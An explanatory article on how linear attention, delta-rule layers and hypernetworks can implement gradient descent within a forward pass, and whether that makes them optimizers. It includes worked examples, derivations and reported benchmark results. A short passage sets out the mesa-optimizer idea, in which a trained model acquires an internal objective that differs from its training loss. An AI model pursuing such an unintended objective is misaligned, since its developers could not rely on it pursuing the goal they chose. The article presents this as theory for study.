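# Implicit gradient descent in attention and hypernetworks, and whether such systems are optimizers

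## Optimized systems, optimizers, and adaptation without a training loop

Neural networks get their abilities from training, which makes many small corrections to the numbers inside them, called weights, usually by gradient descent. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the network computes each answer in a forward pass, a single run from input to output. Some networks still adapt after training. A language model, for example, can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Certain layers, given suitable weights, return exactly what a step of gradient descent would return, although their code contains no gradient descent. Researchers call this implicit gradient descent. Hypernetworks generate the weights of another network in one pass, replacing a training run. Whether such systems are optimizers depends on whether the word describes how a system is built or only what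 it computes.

### Loss, gradient step and learning rate

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and predicts a number y from a number x as wx. Its only training example is x = 2 and y = 6, so the right weight is 3. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is. A common choice is half the squared error, L(w) = ½(wx − y)². If w starts at 0, the prediction is 0 and the loss is 18.

The gradient is the slope of the loss as w changes. For this loss it equals (wx − y)x, which comes to −12 at w = 0, so a small increase in w lowers the loss. A gradient step moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply, and a chosen number called the learning rate, η, sets how far:

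new w = w − η(wx − y)x

With η = 0.1, the first step takes w from 0 to 1.2 and the loss from 18 to 6.48. The second takes w to 1.92 and the loss to about 2.33. The steps shrink because the error shrinks. A learning rate of 0.25 would reach w = 3 in one step. At 0.5, the weight would jump to 6, where the loss is 18 again, and any higher rate would make the loss grow. The same rule applies in a network with billions of weights, where the gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight.

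When gradient descent starts from a weight of zero, the first prediction is zero, so the error equals the target and the new weight is ηyx, the learning rate times the target times the input. With several examples, the new weight is the sum η Σ yᵢxᵢ. Someone who found that sum in a program would have no particular reason to suspect that a loss was involved.

### Attention with and without softmax

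Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, use attention to move information between positions in the input. The model represents each input token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector. Three trained weight matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. Roughly, a query serves as a search term, a key as the label on a stored item, and a value as the item's content.

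In the standard version, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the layer takes the dot product of a query with every key and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key. It then applies a softmax, which exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, giving positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values, with more weight on those whose keys match the query.

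Linear attention omits the softmax. Its output for a query q is Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q), the sum of the values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. If two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 10 and 20, linear attention returns 10 for the query (1, 0). Softmax attention, without the square-root scaling, weights the values by about 0.73 and 0.27 and returns 12.7. Doubling the query to (2, 0) doubles the linear output to 20 but lowers the softmax output to 11.2. The softmax output stays between 10 and 20 for every query.

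Without the softmax, the attention output Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) can also be written as (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q. A program can therefore add up the products of values and keys, store the total as a matrix S, and multiply S by each new query. In the example, S is (10, 20). Each new token adds one more product to S, so the program does not have to keep the old tokens in memory. In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) used this to make the computation for attention grow in proportion to the length of the input, rather than its square as with softmax attention. They reported predictions up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences. Unlike the simplest form, their layer first passes queries and keys through a fixed function and also divides by a normalizing sum. Exact softmax attention cannot be computed this way, since S would need infinitely many entries.

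S multiplies an input to give an output, like any other weight matrix. Researchers call such a matrix fast weights because the model rewrites it while processing its input. The slow weights, including the three matrices that produce queries, keys and values, stay fixed after training. The entries of S are sums of products of values and keys, much like the target-times-input products above, and under the right conditions a linear attention layer can equal a gradient step.

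### Adapting a trained model

Fine-tuning, the usual way to fit a trained model to a new task, runs more gradient descent on examples of that task. In in-context learning, the user instead puts the examples into the prompt, and the model's answers improve while its trained weights stay unchanged. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, typically with 10 to 100 examples in the prompt. On CoQA, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-3's score rose from 81.5 with no examples to 85.0 with several. The paper described in-context learning as an inner loop within the forward pass, and left open whether the model learns a task at that moment or recognizes one from its training. Gradient descent is one proposed explanation of in-context learning; *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also lists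 Bayesian inference, linear regression and others.

A LoRA adapter reduces the number of weights trained during fine-tuning, but it still requires training. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze a model's original weights, added the product BA of two thin matrices to selected weight matrices W₀, and trained only B and A. A GPT-3 weight matrix with 12,288 rows and columns has about 151 million weights, while its rank-4 adapter, in which B has four columns and A has four rows, has about 98,000. A whole set of adapters for GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model, and an operator can switch the model to another task by swapping the set.

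A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. In *HyperNetworks*, Ha, Dai and Le (2016) used one to generate a layer of 12,544 weights for a classifier of handwritten digits. The hypernetwork had 4,240 weights of its own and took a vector of four learned numbers as input. The classifier reached 99.24% accuracy, against 99.28% for the conventional method. Gradient descent is still needed, but it happens earlier and updates the hypernetwork instead of the target network. As *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) explains, the target network's loss is propagated back through that network into the hypernetwork, so training doesn't require a correct set of weights to copy. Once trained, a hypernetwork that takes a task description as input can generate weights for that task in one forward pass. If it generates a LoRA adapter, that pass replaces a fine-tuning run.

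### The structural definition of an optimizer

All of these systems are products of optimization, but whether any of them also optimizes is a separate question. The usual vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A learning algorithm qualifies because it searches for weights that give a low loss. So does a planning algorithm that compares possible plans and picks the best. An optimized system is one that an optimizer has shaped, whether or not it optimizes anything itself. For example, training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier does not generally run any optimization of its own.

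On this account, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and is "not a property of its input-output behavior". Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap. The cap runs no search and represents no goal, even though an observer could describe it as maximizing the water inside the bottle. The person who designed it searched among possible tools for keeping the water in.

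The example appeared earlier in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, a blog post by Filan that credits Abram Demski with the idea. Filan used it against definitions that count a system as an optimizer whenever some quantity ends up much higher than it would have without the system. He added his own liver as a harder case. It greatly increases his bank balance, because he would earn nothing if it stopped working, but it seems wrong to call it an optimizer of his bank balance. Filan wanted a definition that a programmer could check from source code, without running the program. He gave the example of gradient ascent, which maximizes an objective, whereas gradient descent minimizes one. He could recognize it by its steps, because each iteration improves the objective a little.

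Filan's practical worry was that people might write code containing optimizers without realizing it. Hubinger and colleagues used the term "mesa-optimizer" for such a case, in which a trained model is itself an optimizer. Its objective would be whatever training happened to produce, which need not match the loss the programmers chose. In their toy example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red may learn to head for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets doors of another color, such as blue. They also distinguish the objective a system uses internally from its behavioral objective, which an observer would infer from what it does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective in the trivial sense that it behaves like a bottle cap. They conceded that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a given model is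 one.

### Function, algorithm and implementation

A definition based on internal structure needs a way to describe structure separately from behavior. For example, two programs can sort the same list of numbers in different ways. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Given 5, 2, 4, 1, it builds 5, then 2 5, then 2 4 5, then 1 2 4 5. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half, and joins them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers, so 2 5 and 1 4 become 1 2 4 5. On 1,000 numbers in the worst order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort makes fewer than 10,000. Both return the same list, so someone who saw only the output could not tell which program had run.

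The two programs compute the same function, meaning the mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of the steps in between. They use different algorithms, which are general procedures for getting from input to output. An implementation is the actual steps and stored quantities a particular system uses to compute its function. One algorithm can have many implementations, as when merge sort is written in two programming languages.

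This division goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) explains it with a cash register. The first level is what the register computes, which is addition. The second is how it does so, using a notation for numbers and a procedure, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The third is the physical system that carries out the procedure, which could be the register's circuits or a child with a pencil. For language models, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places this third level in the network's weights and units.

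In a trained network, the algorithm is harder to find than the architecture or the training objective. Programmers write those two, but training produces the procedure that the network follows, and no line of code states it. Behavior gives some clues because, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. Ku and colleagues describe such a failure in GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. If a program counted one letter at a time, its accuracy would not depend on how common the answer was. But if two systems give the same output for every input, mistakes included, an investigator has to look inside them to tell whether their algorithms differ.

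Whether a system's internal workings matter depends on the term being applied to it. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, contrast a simulated calculator, which really adds because a calculator only has to carry out the right computation, with a simulated hurricane, which lacks the wind and water that a real one needs. Hubinger and colleagues define "optimizer" by the algorithm a system runs. By their definition, a program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe by searching through possible moves is an optimizer, and one that follows fixed rules is not, even if the two always make the same moves.

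The one-weight model gives a pair of programs that is harder to classify. One stores the loss, computes its slope at w = 0 and takes a step with a learning rate of 0.1. The other just multiplies the input by the target and then by 0.1, with no loss or slope in its code. The two programs return the same result for every example, such as 1.2 when x = 2 and y = 6. Is a layer an optimizer if it returns what a gradient step would return but has no optimizer in its code?

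## Proof that linear attention can equal a gradient step

A program that only multiplies inputs by targets can match a gradient step on one weight. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) proved that a linear attention layer can do the same for many weights, by writing down the layer's matrices for linear regression. The layer's input contains (x, y) pairs followed by a query x without its y. For that query, the layer returns exactly what a linear model would predict after one gradient step on the pairs.

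*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) had already shown that a linear layer trained by gradient descent gives the same outputs as unnormalized attention over its training inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues started from the attention layer instead and looked for weight matrices that would make it perform a gradient step.

### From updating weights to updating targets

Call the N pairs (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), where each x and y may be a vector. A linear model predicts Wx, with W a matrix of weights. The loss is half the average squared error:

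L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The gradient of this loss is the average, over the pairs, of the error times the input, so a step with learning rate η changes the weights by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

This is the one-weight rule again, with a matrix in place of w. An attention layer can't apply it directly, because its trained matrices stay fixed and only the token vectors change as they pass through. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore moved the change from the weights to the data. After the step, the error on pair j is

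(W + ΔW)xⱼ − yⱼ = Wxⱼ − (yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ)

The left side has the new weights and the old target, while the right side has the old weights and a target shifted by ΔWxⱼ. Both sides give the same error, so the loss is the same. In the one-weight example, the first step raised the prediction from 0 to 2.4, which is 3.6 short of the target of 6. Keeping w at 0 and lowering the target to 3.6 leaves the same gap.

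What remains is to compute the shift. Multiplying ΔW by xⱼ gives

ΔWxⱼ = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ)

The dot product xᵢ·xⱼ is a single number, so the right side is a sum of vectors weighted by dot products, which is the formula for linear attention. The query is xⱼ, the keys are the inputs xᵢ, and the values are the errors.

### The matrices that carry out the step

In the construction, each token holds a whole pair, with x in its first entries and y in its last. The query token has no known y, so its last entries hold −W₀x, where W₀ is the linear model's starting weight matrix. These entries are zero if W₀ is zero. Besides the key, query and value matrices, a standard attention layer has a projection matrix P, which multiplies the attention output before the layer adds it to the token. In the table, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and a semicolon separates the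 rows of blocks.

| Matrix | Blocks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Key, W_K | (I, 0; 0, 0) | turns (x, y) into (x, 0) |
| Query, W_Q | (I, 0; 0, 0) | turns (x, y) into (x, 0) |
| Value, W_V | (0, 0; W₀, −I) | turns (x, y) into (0, W₀x − y) |
| Projection, P | (η/N)I | multiplies the result by η/N |

With these matrices, the layer adds (0, −ΔWxⱼ) to token j. This leaves the input entries unchanged and shifts the target entries by exactly the amount the gradient step requires. In the query token, −W₀x becomes −(W₀ + ΔW)x. The final projection that transformers usually have can multiply this by −1 to give the updated model's prediction.

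A second layer with the same matrices takes a second gradient step, because its values, W₀xᵢ minus the shifted targets, equal the errors of the model after the first step.

Other matrices also work. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the layer's output depends only on the product of the key and query matrices and the product of the projection and value matrices, and that doubling one product while halving the other leaves the output unchanged. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) uses a simpler version in which the targets are single numbers and gradient descent starts from zero weights. Its layer puts the learning rate in the value matrix and returns η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x) for a query x, with no change of sign. The loss is a sum over the pairs instead of an average, so η already includes the factor 1/N.

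### Two steps on a small problem

Take the pairs x = (1, 0), y = 2 and x = (1, 1), y = 3, with the query (0, 1), a learning rate of 1 and starting weights of zero. The initial predictions are all zero, so the errors are −2 and −3. One gradient step gives the weights

w = ½ [2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1)] = (2.5, 1.5)

and a prediction of 1.5 for the query. The attention layer never forms these weights. It takes the dot products of the query with the two inputs, which are 0 and 1, and returns ½ (2·0 + 3·1) = 1.5.

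In the full construction, the tokens are (1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 3), and the query token is (0, 1, 0). The first layer subtracts the updated model's predictions, 2.5 and 4, from the target entries, 2 and 3, which leaves −0.5 and −1. Both predictions are too high, so the second step lowers the weights to (1.75, 1.0).

| Stage | Weights in gradient descent | Target entries in the layer | Prediction for the query | Loss |
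|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 2, 3 | 0 | 3.25 |
| After one step or layer | (2.5, 1.5) | −0.5, −1 | 1.5 | 0.3125 |
| After two steps or layers | (1.75, 1.0) | 0.25, 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.03125 |
| Exact least squares | (2, 1) | 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

After two steps the prediction for this query is right, but the weights are still wrong. For the query (1, 0), the model would predict 1.75 instead of 2.

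The target entries hold the part of each target that the model has yet to account for. *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* (2026) writes gradient descent entirely in this form, without weights. Each new prediction equals the old one minus the learning rate times an average over the pairs, where each pair's term is its error multiplied by the dot product of its input with the query. One linear attention layer performs one update, so a stack of T layers can match T steps.

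The first layer starts from zero weights, so, as in the single-weight case, each error depends only on the target, and the first step uses no feedback about how well the model is doing. Feedback begins in the second layer, through the shifted targets. Delta-rule layers, by contrast, correct for the current error at every token.

### What the proof requires

The proof only works for attention without softmax. Doubling a linear model's input doubles its prediction. Doubling the query also doubles the output of linear attention, but not that of softmax attention, so no linear model can match softmax attention for every query.

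Each token also has to contain both an input and its target, since the value at a position must include the error for the key at that position. Text doesn't normally have this form, because a question and its answer occupy different tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that an earlier attention layer, with or without softmax, can use the tokens' positions to copy each target into the token that holds its input. A model that reads separate tokens can therefore use one layer to copy the targets and the next to take the gradient step.

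The starting weights W₀ must be zero or appear somewhere in the trained matrices. Von Oswald and colleagues put W₀ into the value matrix. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) puts W₀ into the layer that follows attention and again obtains one exact step on squared error. In both versions, W₀ is the same for every prompt.

The query token should supply a query but no key or value, because it is not one of the training pairs. With W₀ = 0, this makes no difference in the first layer, where the query token's value is zero. But if the second layer treated the query token as a third pair, the prediction in the example would be 0.25 instead of 1.0. Stacked layers also need the tokens of earlier pairs to attend to later ones, which is impossible in language models whose tokens attend only to what came before.

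The projection matrix contains 1/N, but a trained matrix can't change with the number of examples in the prompt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that nothing explains how a model would arrive at the right value, and that the formula becomes infinite when there are no examples. This is a smaller problem than it sounds, because a layer with a fixed projection still takes a gradient step on the summed loss that Mahankali and colleagues use, and with no examples it adds nothing. Only the size of the step relative to the average loss changes with the number of examples. If the prompt in the example listed both pairs twice and the projection stayed at ½, the layer would still take a gradient step, but the first step would go to (5, 3) and raise the loss from 3.25 to 8.5.

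Finally, the gradient step updates a linear model. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the true relation between x and y is nonlinear, linear attention learns only the linear part, and the rest acts like noise in the data. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that in a full transformer, a feedforward network placed before the attention layer can turn each x into features m(x), and the attention layer then takes a gradient step on a linear model of those features. The result can be a nonlinear function of x, though the step changes only the linear model.

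### Different losses with the same first step

The derivation began with squared error, but the finished layer doesn't determine that choice. Consider the inner-product loss

−(1/N) Σ yᵢ·(Wxᵢ)

which rewards predictions that point in the same direction as the targets, and the longer the better. Its gradient is −(1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ, whatever the weights are. From zero, a step with learning rate η therefore leads to (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ, the same weights that a step on squared error gives. In the example, both losses lead to (2.5, 1.5), and hence to the same prediction for every possible query.

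Expanding the squared error shows why. For a single pair with a number as its target,

½(w·x − y)² = ½(w·x)² − y(w·x) + ½y²

The middle term is the inner-product loss. The last term is constant and the first has zero gradient at w = 0, so neither affects the first gradient step from there. Adding any other term with zero gradient at w = 0, such as (w·x)⁴, would also leave that step unchanged, so the layer matches a first gradient step on infinitely many losses.

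The two losses give different weights after a second step. On squared error, the second step gives (1.75, 1.0), close to the exact solution. On the inner-product loss, it repeats the first step and gives (5, 3), where the model predicts 5 and 8 for targets of 2 and 3. *FG²-GDN* (2026) calls this objective unbounded because it has no minimum, and larger weights in the same direction always lower it further. If the first-layer computation had an objective, it would matter a great deal which of the two it was, because squared error favors accurate predictions while the inner-product loss favors ever larger ones.

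Researchers have paired linear attention with both losses. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that it equals gradient descent on squared error. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) assigns it a negative inner-product loss, and *It's All Connected* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) lists it under a dot-product objective. The researchers agree about what the layer computes but differ in how they divide that computation into steps.

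Sun and colleagues compute every gradient at the starting weights of zero, so the whole sum is one large step. In the inner-product account, the layer takes a small step at each token, starting from the fast weights accumulated so far. Those weights are no longer zero after the first token, so a step on squared error would have to include the current prediction. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) derive both updates in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* and show that the inner-product loss removes the error term, leaving the plain addition that linear attention performs. Linear attention therefore matches a single gradient step from zero on either loss, but matches token-by-token steps only on the inner-product loss.

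*Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) offers another description of linear attention, as a regression that ignores correlations between tokens. In the example, the sum of target-times-input products is (5, 3). Multiplying this sum by the inverse of the matrix Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, which records how much the inputs overlap, gives the exact least-squares solution, (2, 1). Linear attention skips this multiplication and only rescales (5, 3) by a fixed number. If the two inputs had been (1, 0) and (0, 1), which don't overlap, rescaling by 1 would have reproduced both targets exactly.

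*Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) presents a proof that softmax attention equals one gradient step on an inner-product loss, for a model that is linear in transformed inputs. This does not contradict the need to leave out the softmax, because the model is different. The exact transformation has infinitely many entries, and the loss must contain the softmax's normalizing sum, which changes from query to query, so each query in effect has its own loss.

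Dherin and colleagues point out that any process that adds something to a set of weights can be written as gradient descent, by choosing a linear loss whose slope is the negative of whatever the process adds. Even adding a $4 item to a bill is a gradient step, with a learning rate of 1, on a loss equal to −4 times the total. Dherin and colleagues conclude that the interesting part of such a result is the particular form of the gradient, since any additive update can be written as gradient descent. The gradient is more interesting in the squared-error reading of linear attention than in the bill example, because this reading uses a standard loss on the pairs in the prompt and, in stacked layers, correctly predicts the second step, which the inner-product loss gets wrong.

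### Existence proofs and trained models

The construction shows that a transformer can implement gradient descent using only one attention head in one layer per step. The head's matrices are made of zeros, identity blocks and the starting weights. An alternative that Akyürek and colleagues developed in parallel needed several layers in sequence for a single step. Before these results, someone could reasonably have doubted that a forward pass could run a learning algorithm at all.

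The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but trained models may not have them. Shen and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses. The weaker is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning match gradient descent. The stronger is that the two match for any well-defined task, with whatever weights pretraining on text produces. The construction proves the weaker hypothesis for linear regression and provides no evidence for the stronger one. Experiments on small transformers can test whether training on regression problems leads to the constructed weights.

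The identity also doesn't establish that a layer with exactly these matrices represents a loss. In the worked example, the first layer multiplies targets by dot products, and the second multiplies errors by dot products. Neither layer computes 3.25, 0.3125 or any other value of the loss. That alone doesn't show that the layers don't represent a loss, because an ordinary gradient-descent program can also skip computing the loss if its programmer has worked out the gradient by hand.

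Sun and colleagues built a test-time training layer with a squared-error loss in its code, on which it takes explicit gradient steps during inference. They set it up to produce the same outputs as linear attention, which has no loss written into it, and trained a language model with 125 million weights using each layer. Both models reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) of 15.23.

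## Delta-rule layers as gradient descent, one token at a time

A linear attention layer adds each new token to its fast weights regardless of what they already return for that token's key. A delta-rule layer first computes what the weights return for the key, then changes them in proportion to the difference between that value and the new one. Each update is therefore a gradient step on the squared error between the two values, whatever the current weights are. Several large language models released since 2025 contain delta-rule layers.

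### An editable memory and a gradient step

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, treated linear attention as a memory for pairs of keys and values, and found that its capacity is limited. Looking up a key returns its value with no other values mixed in only if the key's dot product with every other key is zero. At most d keys with d entries can meet this condition, so the values interfere once a text has more than d tokens. The layer also can't replace an outdated value, because it adds each new pair without looking up the value already stored for that key.

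Their alternative, DeltaNet, first looks up Sk, the value that the fast weights S return for the new key k. It then adds a correction:

new S = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

If the key has length one, this moves the stored value a fraction β of the way toward the new value v. So far there is no loss in the description. But take half the squared error on the current pair:

L(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖²

Its gradient is (Sk − v)kᵀ, the error times the input, as in the earlier linear models. One step with learning rate β gives

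new S = S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ = S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

which is DeltaNet's update. In the last form, S(I − βkkᵀ) weakens whatever S held in the direction of k, and βvkᵀ writes the new pair. Linear attention only writes: its new S is S + vkᵀ.

| In the layer | In gradient descent |
|---|---|
| Fast weights S | Weights of a linear model |
| Key k | Input |
| Value v | Target |
| Looked-up value Sk | Prediction |
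| Write strength β | Learning rate |

*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the update both as a gradient step and as removing an old value and then writing a new one. The arithmetic is identical, so a programmer could build the layer as an editable memory without thinking about a loss.

The slow weights produce the key, the value and β from each token, so ordinary training determines each inner problem and how large a step the layer takes on it. In DeltaNet, a sigmoid function keeps β between 0 and 1. The inputs and targets in the regression proof were examples from the prompt, but here the network produces the target vector itself. A low inner loss means only that S returns this vector when given the key. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the inner loss adds nothing to the training objective, which is still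 to predict the next token. Training differentiates through the updates, so the slow weights come to produce keys, values and step sizes that make the updates useful for that prediction.

### What error feedback changes

With β = 1 and a key of length one, an update brings the error on the current pair to zero. Suppose a text sets a variable to 2 and later to 5, and the layer gives both tokens the same key. Linear attention adds the values, so the key then returns 7. DeltaNet retrieves 2, computes an error of 3 and adds it, so the key returns 5. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, point out that writing the same pair twice with linear attention stores double the value, whereas with the delta rule the second error is zero and the update changes nothing.

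When keys overlap without being identical, the order of the tokens matters. Take the key (1, 0) with value 2 and the key (0.6, 0.8) with value 1. After the first pair, the fast weights are (2, 0). They return 1.2 for the second key, which is 0.2 too high, so the layer subtracts 0.2 times that key and ends at (1.88, −0.16). In the reverse order, the weights are first (0.6, 0.8). They return 0.6 for the key (1, 0), which is 1.4 too low, so the layer adds 1.4 times that key and ends at (2, 0.8).

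| Method | Fast weights | Returned for (1, 0) | Returned for (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, either order | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Delta rule, (1, 0) first | (1.88, −0.16) | 1.88 | 1 |
| Delta rule, (0.6, 0.8) first | (2.0, 0.8) | 2 | 1.84 |
| Exact least squares, either order | (2.0, −0.25) | 2 | 1 |

The delta rule always gets the latest pair right and disturbs the earlier one a little. Linear attention gets both wrong, and its errors are the same for either order because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The two layers compute different functions of the same keys and values, so someone who saw only the outputs could tell them apart. That was impossible with the program that takes a first gradient step from zero and the one that just multiplies inputs by targets.

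Error feedback also narrows down which loss the layer could be descending, whereas many losses would produce the same first step from zero. The delta rule's update depends on S, so a matching loss must have the gradient (Sk − v)kᵀ at every S, up to an overall scale that β can absorb. With that scale fixed, any two such losses differ only by a constant.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a suitable step size lowers the current token's loss, but they note that the total loss over all tokens can still rise. If the text sets the variable to 2 twice and then to 5, the last update removes a loss of 4.5 on the new pair but adds a loss of 4.5 on each of the two old ones, so the total rises from 4.5 to 9. This is the right behavior for a variable in a program, since only the latest value counts, but a smaller β would work better for noisy measurements of one quantity.

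If the step size is too large, an update can increase the error. Each update multiplies the error on the current pair by 1 − β‖k‖², so with β = 1 and a key of length 2, the error would triple and change sign. Yang and colleagues avoid this by scaling every key to length one. In a model with 340 million weights, this gave a perplexity of 28.03 on Wikipedia text, compared with 31.12 for an earlier scaling that made the entries of each key add up to one. Zhang and colleagues instead divide β by the squared length of the key, plus a small allowance for other terms, and let β go up to 2.

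When β is above 1, the update overshoots its target, which can be useful. Suppose the layer has stored 1 under some key, and a token arrives with that key, the value 0 and β close to 2. The error is −1, the correction is about −2, and the key now returns about −1. The next such token flips it back. A layer can use these flips to track whether it has seen an even or odd number of such tokens. Irie and Gershman report that delta-rule layers can solve this task, called parity, while layers that only add and decay fail at it. At exactly β = 2, the flip leaves the squared error unchanged. The update still has the form of a gradient step, but it doesn't reduce the loss, so the layer is better described as counting than as optimizing.

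Error feedback improves language models moderately. Yang and colleagues compared DeltaNet with gated linear attention, an additive layer whose old entries fade, using models with 340 million weights and equal memory. Both models had short convolutions, which mix neighboring tokens. DeltaNet had a perplexity of 28.24, compared with 29.47 for gated linear attention. On FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents, DeltaNet scored 12.8%, gated linear attention 7.3%, and a transformer with softmax attention 21.4%.

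### Origins and gated variants

Widrow and Hoff published the delta rule in 1960, long before attention, and it became a standard tool of signal processing under the name least mean squares. Separately, von der Malsburg in 1981 and Hinton and Plaut in 1987 proposed networks that combine slow-changing weights with fast-changing ones, or fast weights. According to Irie and Gershman, nobody trained a network to control the fast weights until Schmidhuber's work of the early 1990s.

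In Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers, a slow network reads each input and produces two vectors, whose product changes the weights of a fast network. This made the idea practical, because the slow network can change a 128-by-128 matrix by outputting 256 numbers instead of 16,384. Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention is the same system, apart from normalization, with the two vectors renamed key and value. They then replaced the additive update with the delta rule.

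Later layers added forgetting. At each token, Gated DeltaNet multiplies S by a number λ between 0 and 1, then applies the delta rule to the decayed weights. The slow weights compute λ from the token, so the layer can clear its memory when the topic changes. In the gradient-descent reading, decay corresponds to a penalty on large weights, and Irie and Gershman give a matching loss for each of about ten such layers. For Gated DeltaNet, the strength of the penalty is (1 − λ)/η, where η is the learning rate. Because this loss contains its own learning rate, it looks more like a quantity worked out backwards from the update than a goal that the updates serve. Dherin and colleagues observed that a loss can always be worked out this way for an additive change.

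### Choosing a loss, a model and a solver

Wang and colleagues describe all these layers in a single framework called test-time regression. A layer fits a model that maps the keys seen so far to their values, then applies the model to the query. The layer's designer chooses how much each key-value pair counts in the loss, what kind of model to fit, and how to minimize the loss.

| Layer | Pairs in the loss | Inner model | Solver |
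|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | All, equally | Linear | Least-squares formula without the correction for overlapping keys |
| Gated linear attention | All, older ones counting less | Linear | The same shortened formula |
| DeltaNet | The current one | Linear | One gradient step |
| Mesa layer | All, older ones counting less | Linear | Iteration to near the exact minimum |
| Softmax attention | All, those matching the query counting most | A constant, fitted anew for each query | Exact formula |

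Even softmax attention is in the table, because its output is a weighted average, which is the constant with the lowest weighted squared error. The framework relates a layer's output to a regression problem but leaves open whether any procedure inside the layer searches for the solution. For example, the average of 10 and 20 minimizes the squared error, but a program can compute it without any search by adding the numbers and halving the sum.

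The mesa layer, presented in *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025), does contain such a procedure. At each token, DeltaNet takes one step on one pair, while the mesa layer minimizes the loss on all pairs so far, plus a penalty on large weights. It keeps two running sums, G = Σ vkᵀ, which is the fast weights of linear attention, and H = Σ kkᵀ, which is the overlap matrix from the exact least-squares solution. Without the penalty and the forgetting, the output for a query q is GH⁻¹q.

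Computing the inverse directly would be slow and hard to run in parallel. Instead, the layer solves Hq* = q for an adjusted query q* using conjugate gradients, a standard method that improves an approximate solution of linear equations step by step. In the example with overlapping keys, G is (2.6, 0.8), and for the query (1, 0) the adjusted query is (1, −0.75). The output is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the correct value. The order of the pairs doesn't affect the result. DeltaNet's order dependence therefore comes from its solver, and a layer that optimizes more thoroughly can avoid it. Forgetting makes order matter again because it gives recent pairs more weight.

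With zero steps, the adjusted query is the original one and the mesa layer becomes gated linear attention. More steps move the adjusted query toward the exact solution. Von Oswald and colleagues trained with 30 steps, but at inference they could let each attention head stop once its remaining error was small enough, which cut the average to about nine steps with no loss of quality. The number of steps varied widely between heads, and in each layer one or two heads needed more as the text grew longer. The mesa layer is the only one in the table whose code contains an iterative search with a test for when to stop.

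Thorough optimization improved language modeling only slightly. Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with a billion weights, differing only in layer type, on 50 billion tokens of text. They also tested the models on recall tasks, which require finding information given earlier in the text.

| Layer | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on recall tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 11.77 | 39.6% |
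| DeltaNet | 11.73 | 40.5% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 11.58 | 39.5% |
| Mesa layer | 11.49 | 41.8% |

A transformer with softmax attention scored 52.3% on the recall tasks, well ahead of all four. The best solution to the inner problem is also not always the best answer. If the text sets a variable to 2 and then to 5, the least-squares solution without forgetting is 3.5, although the variable's current value is 5.

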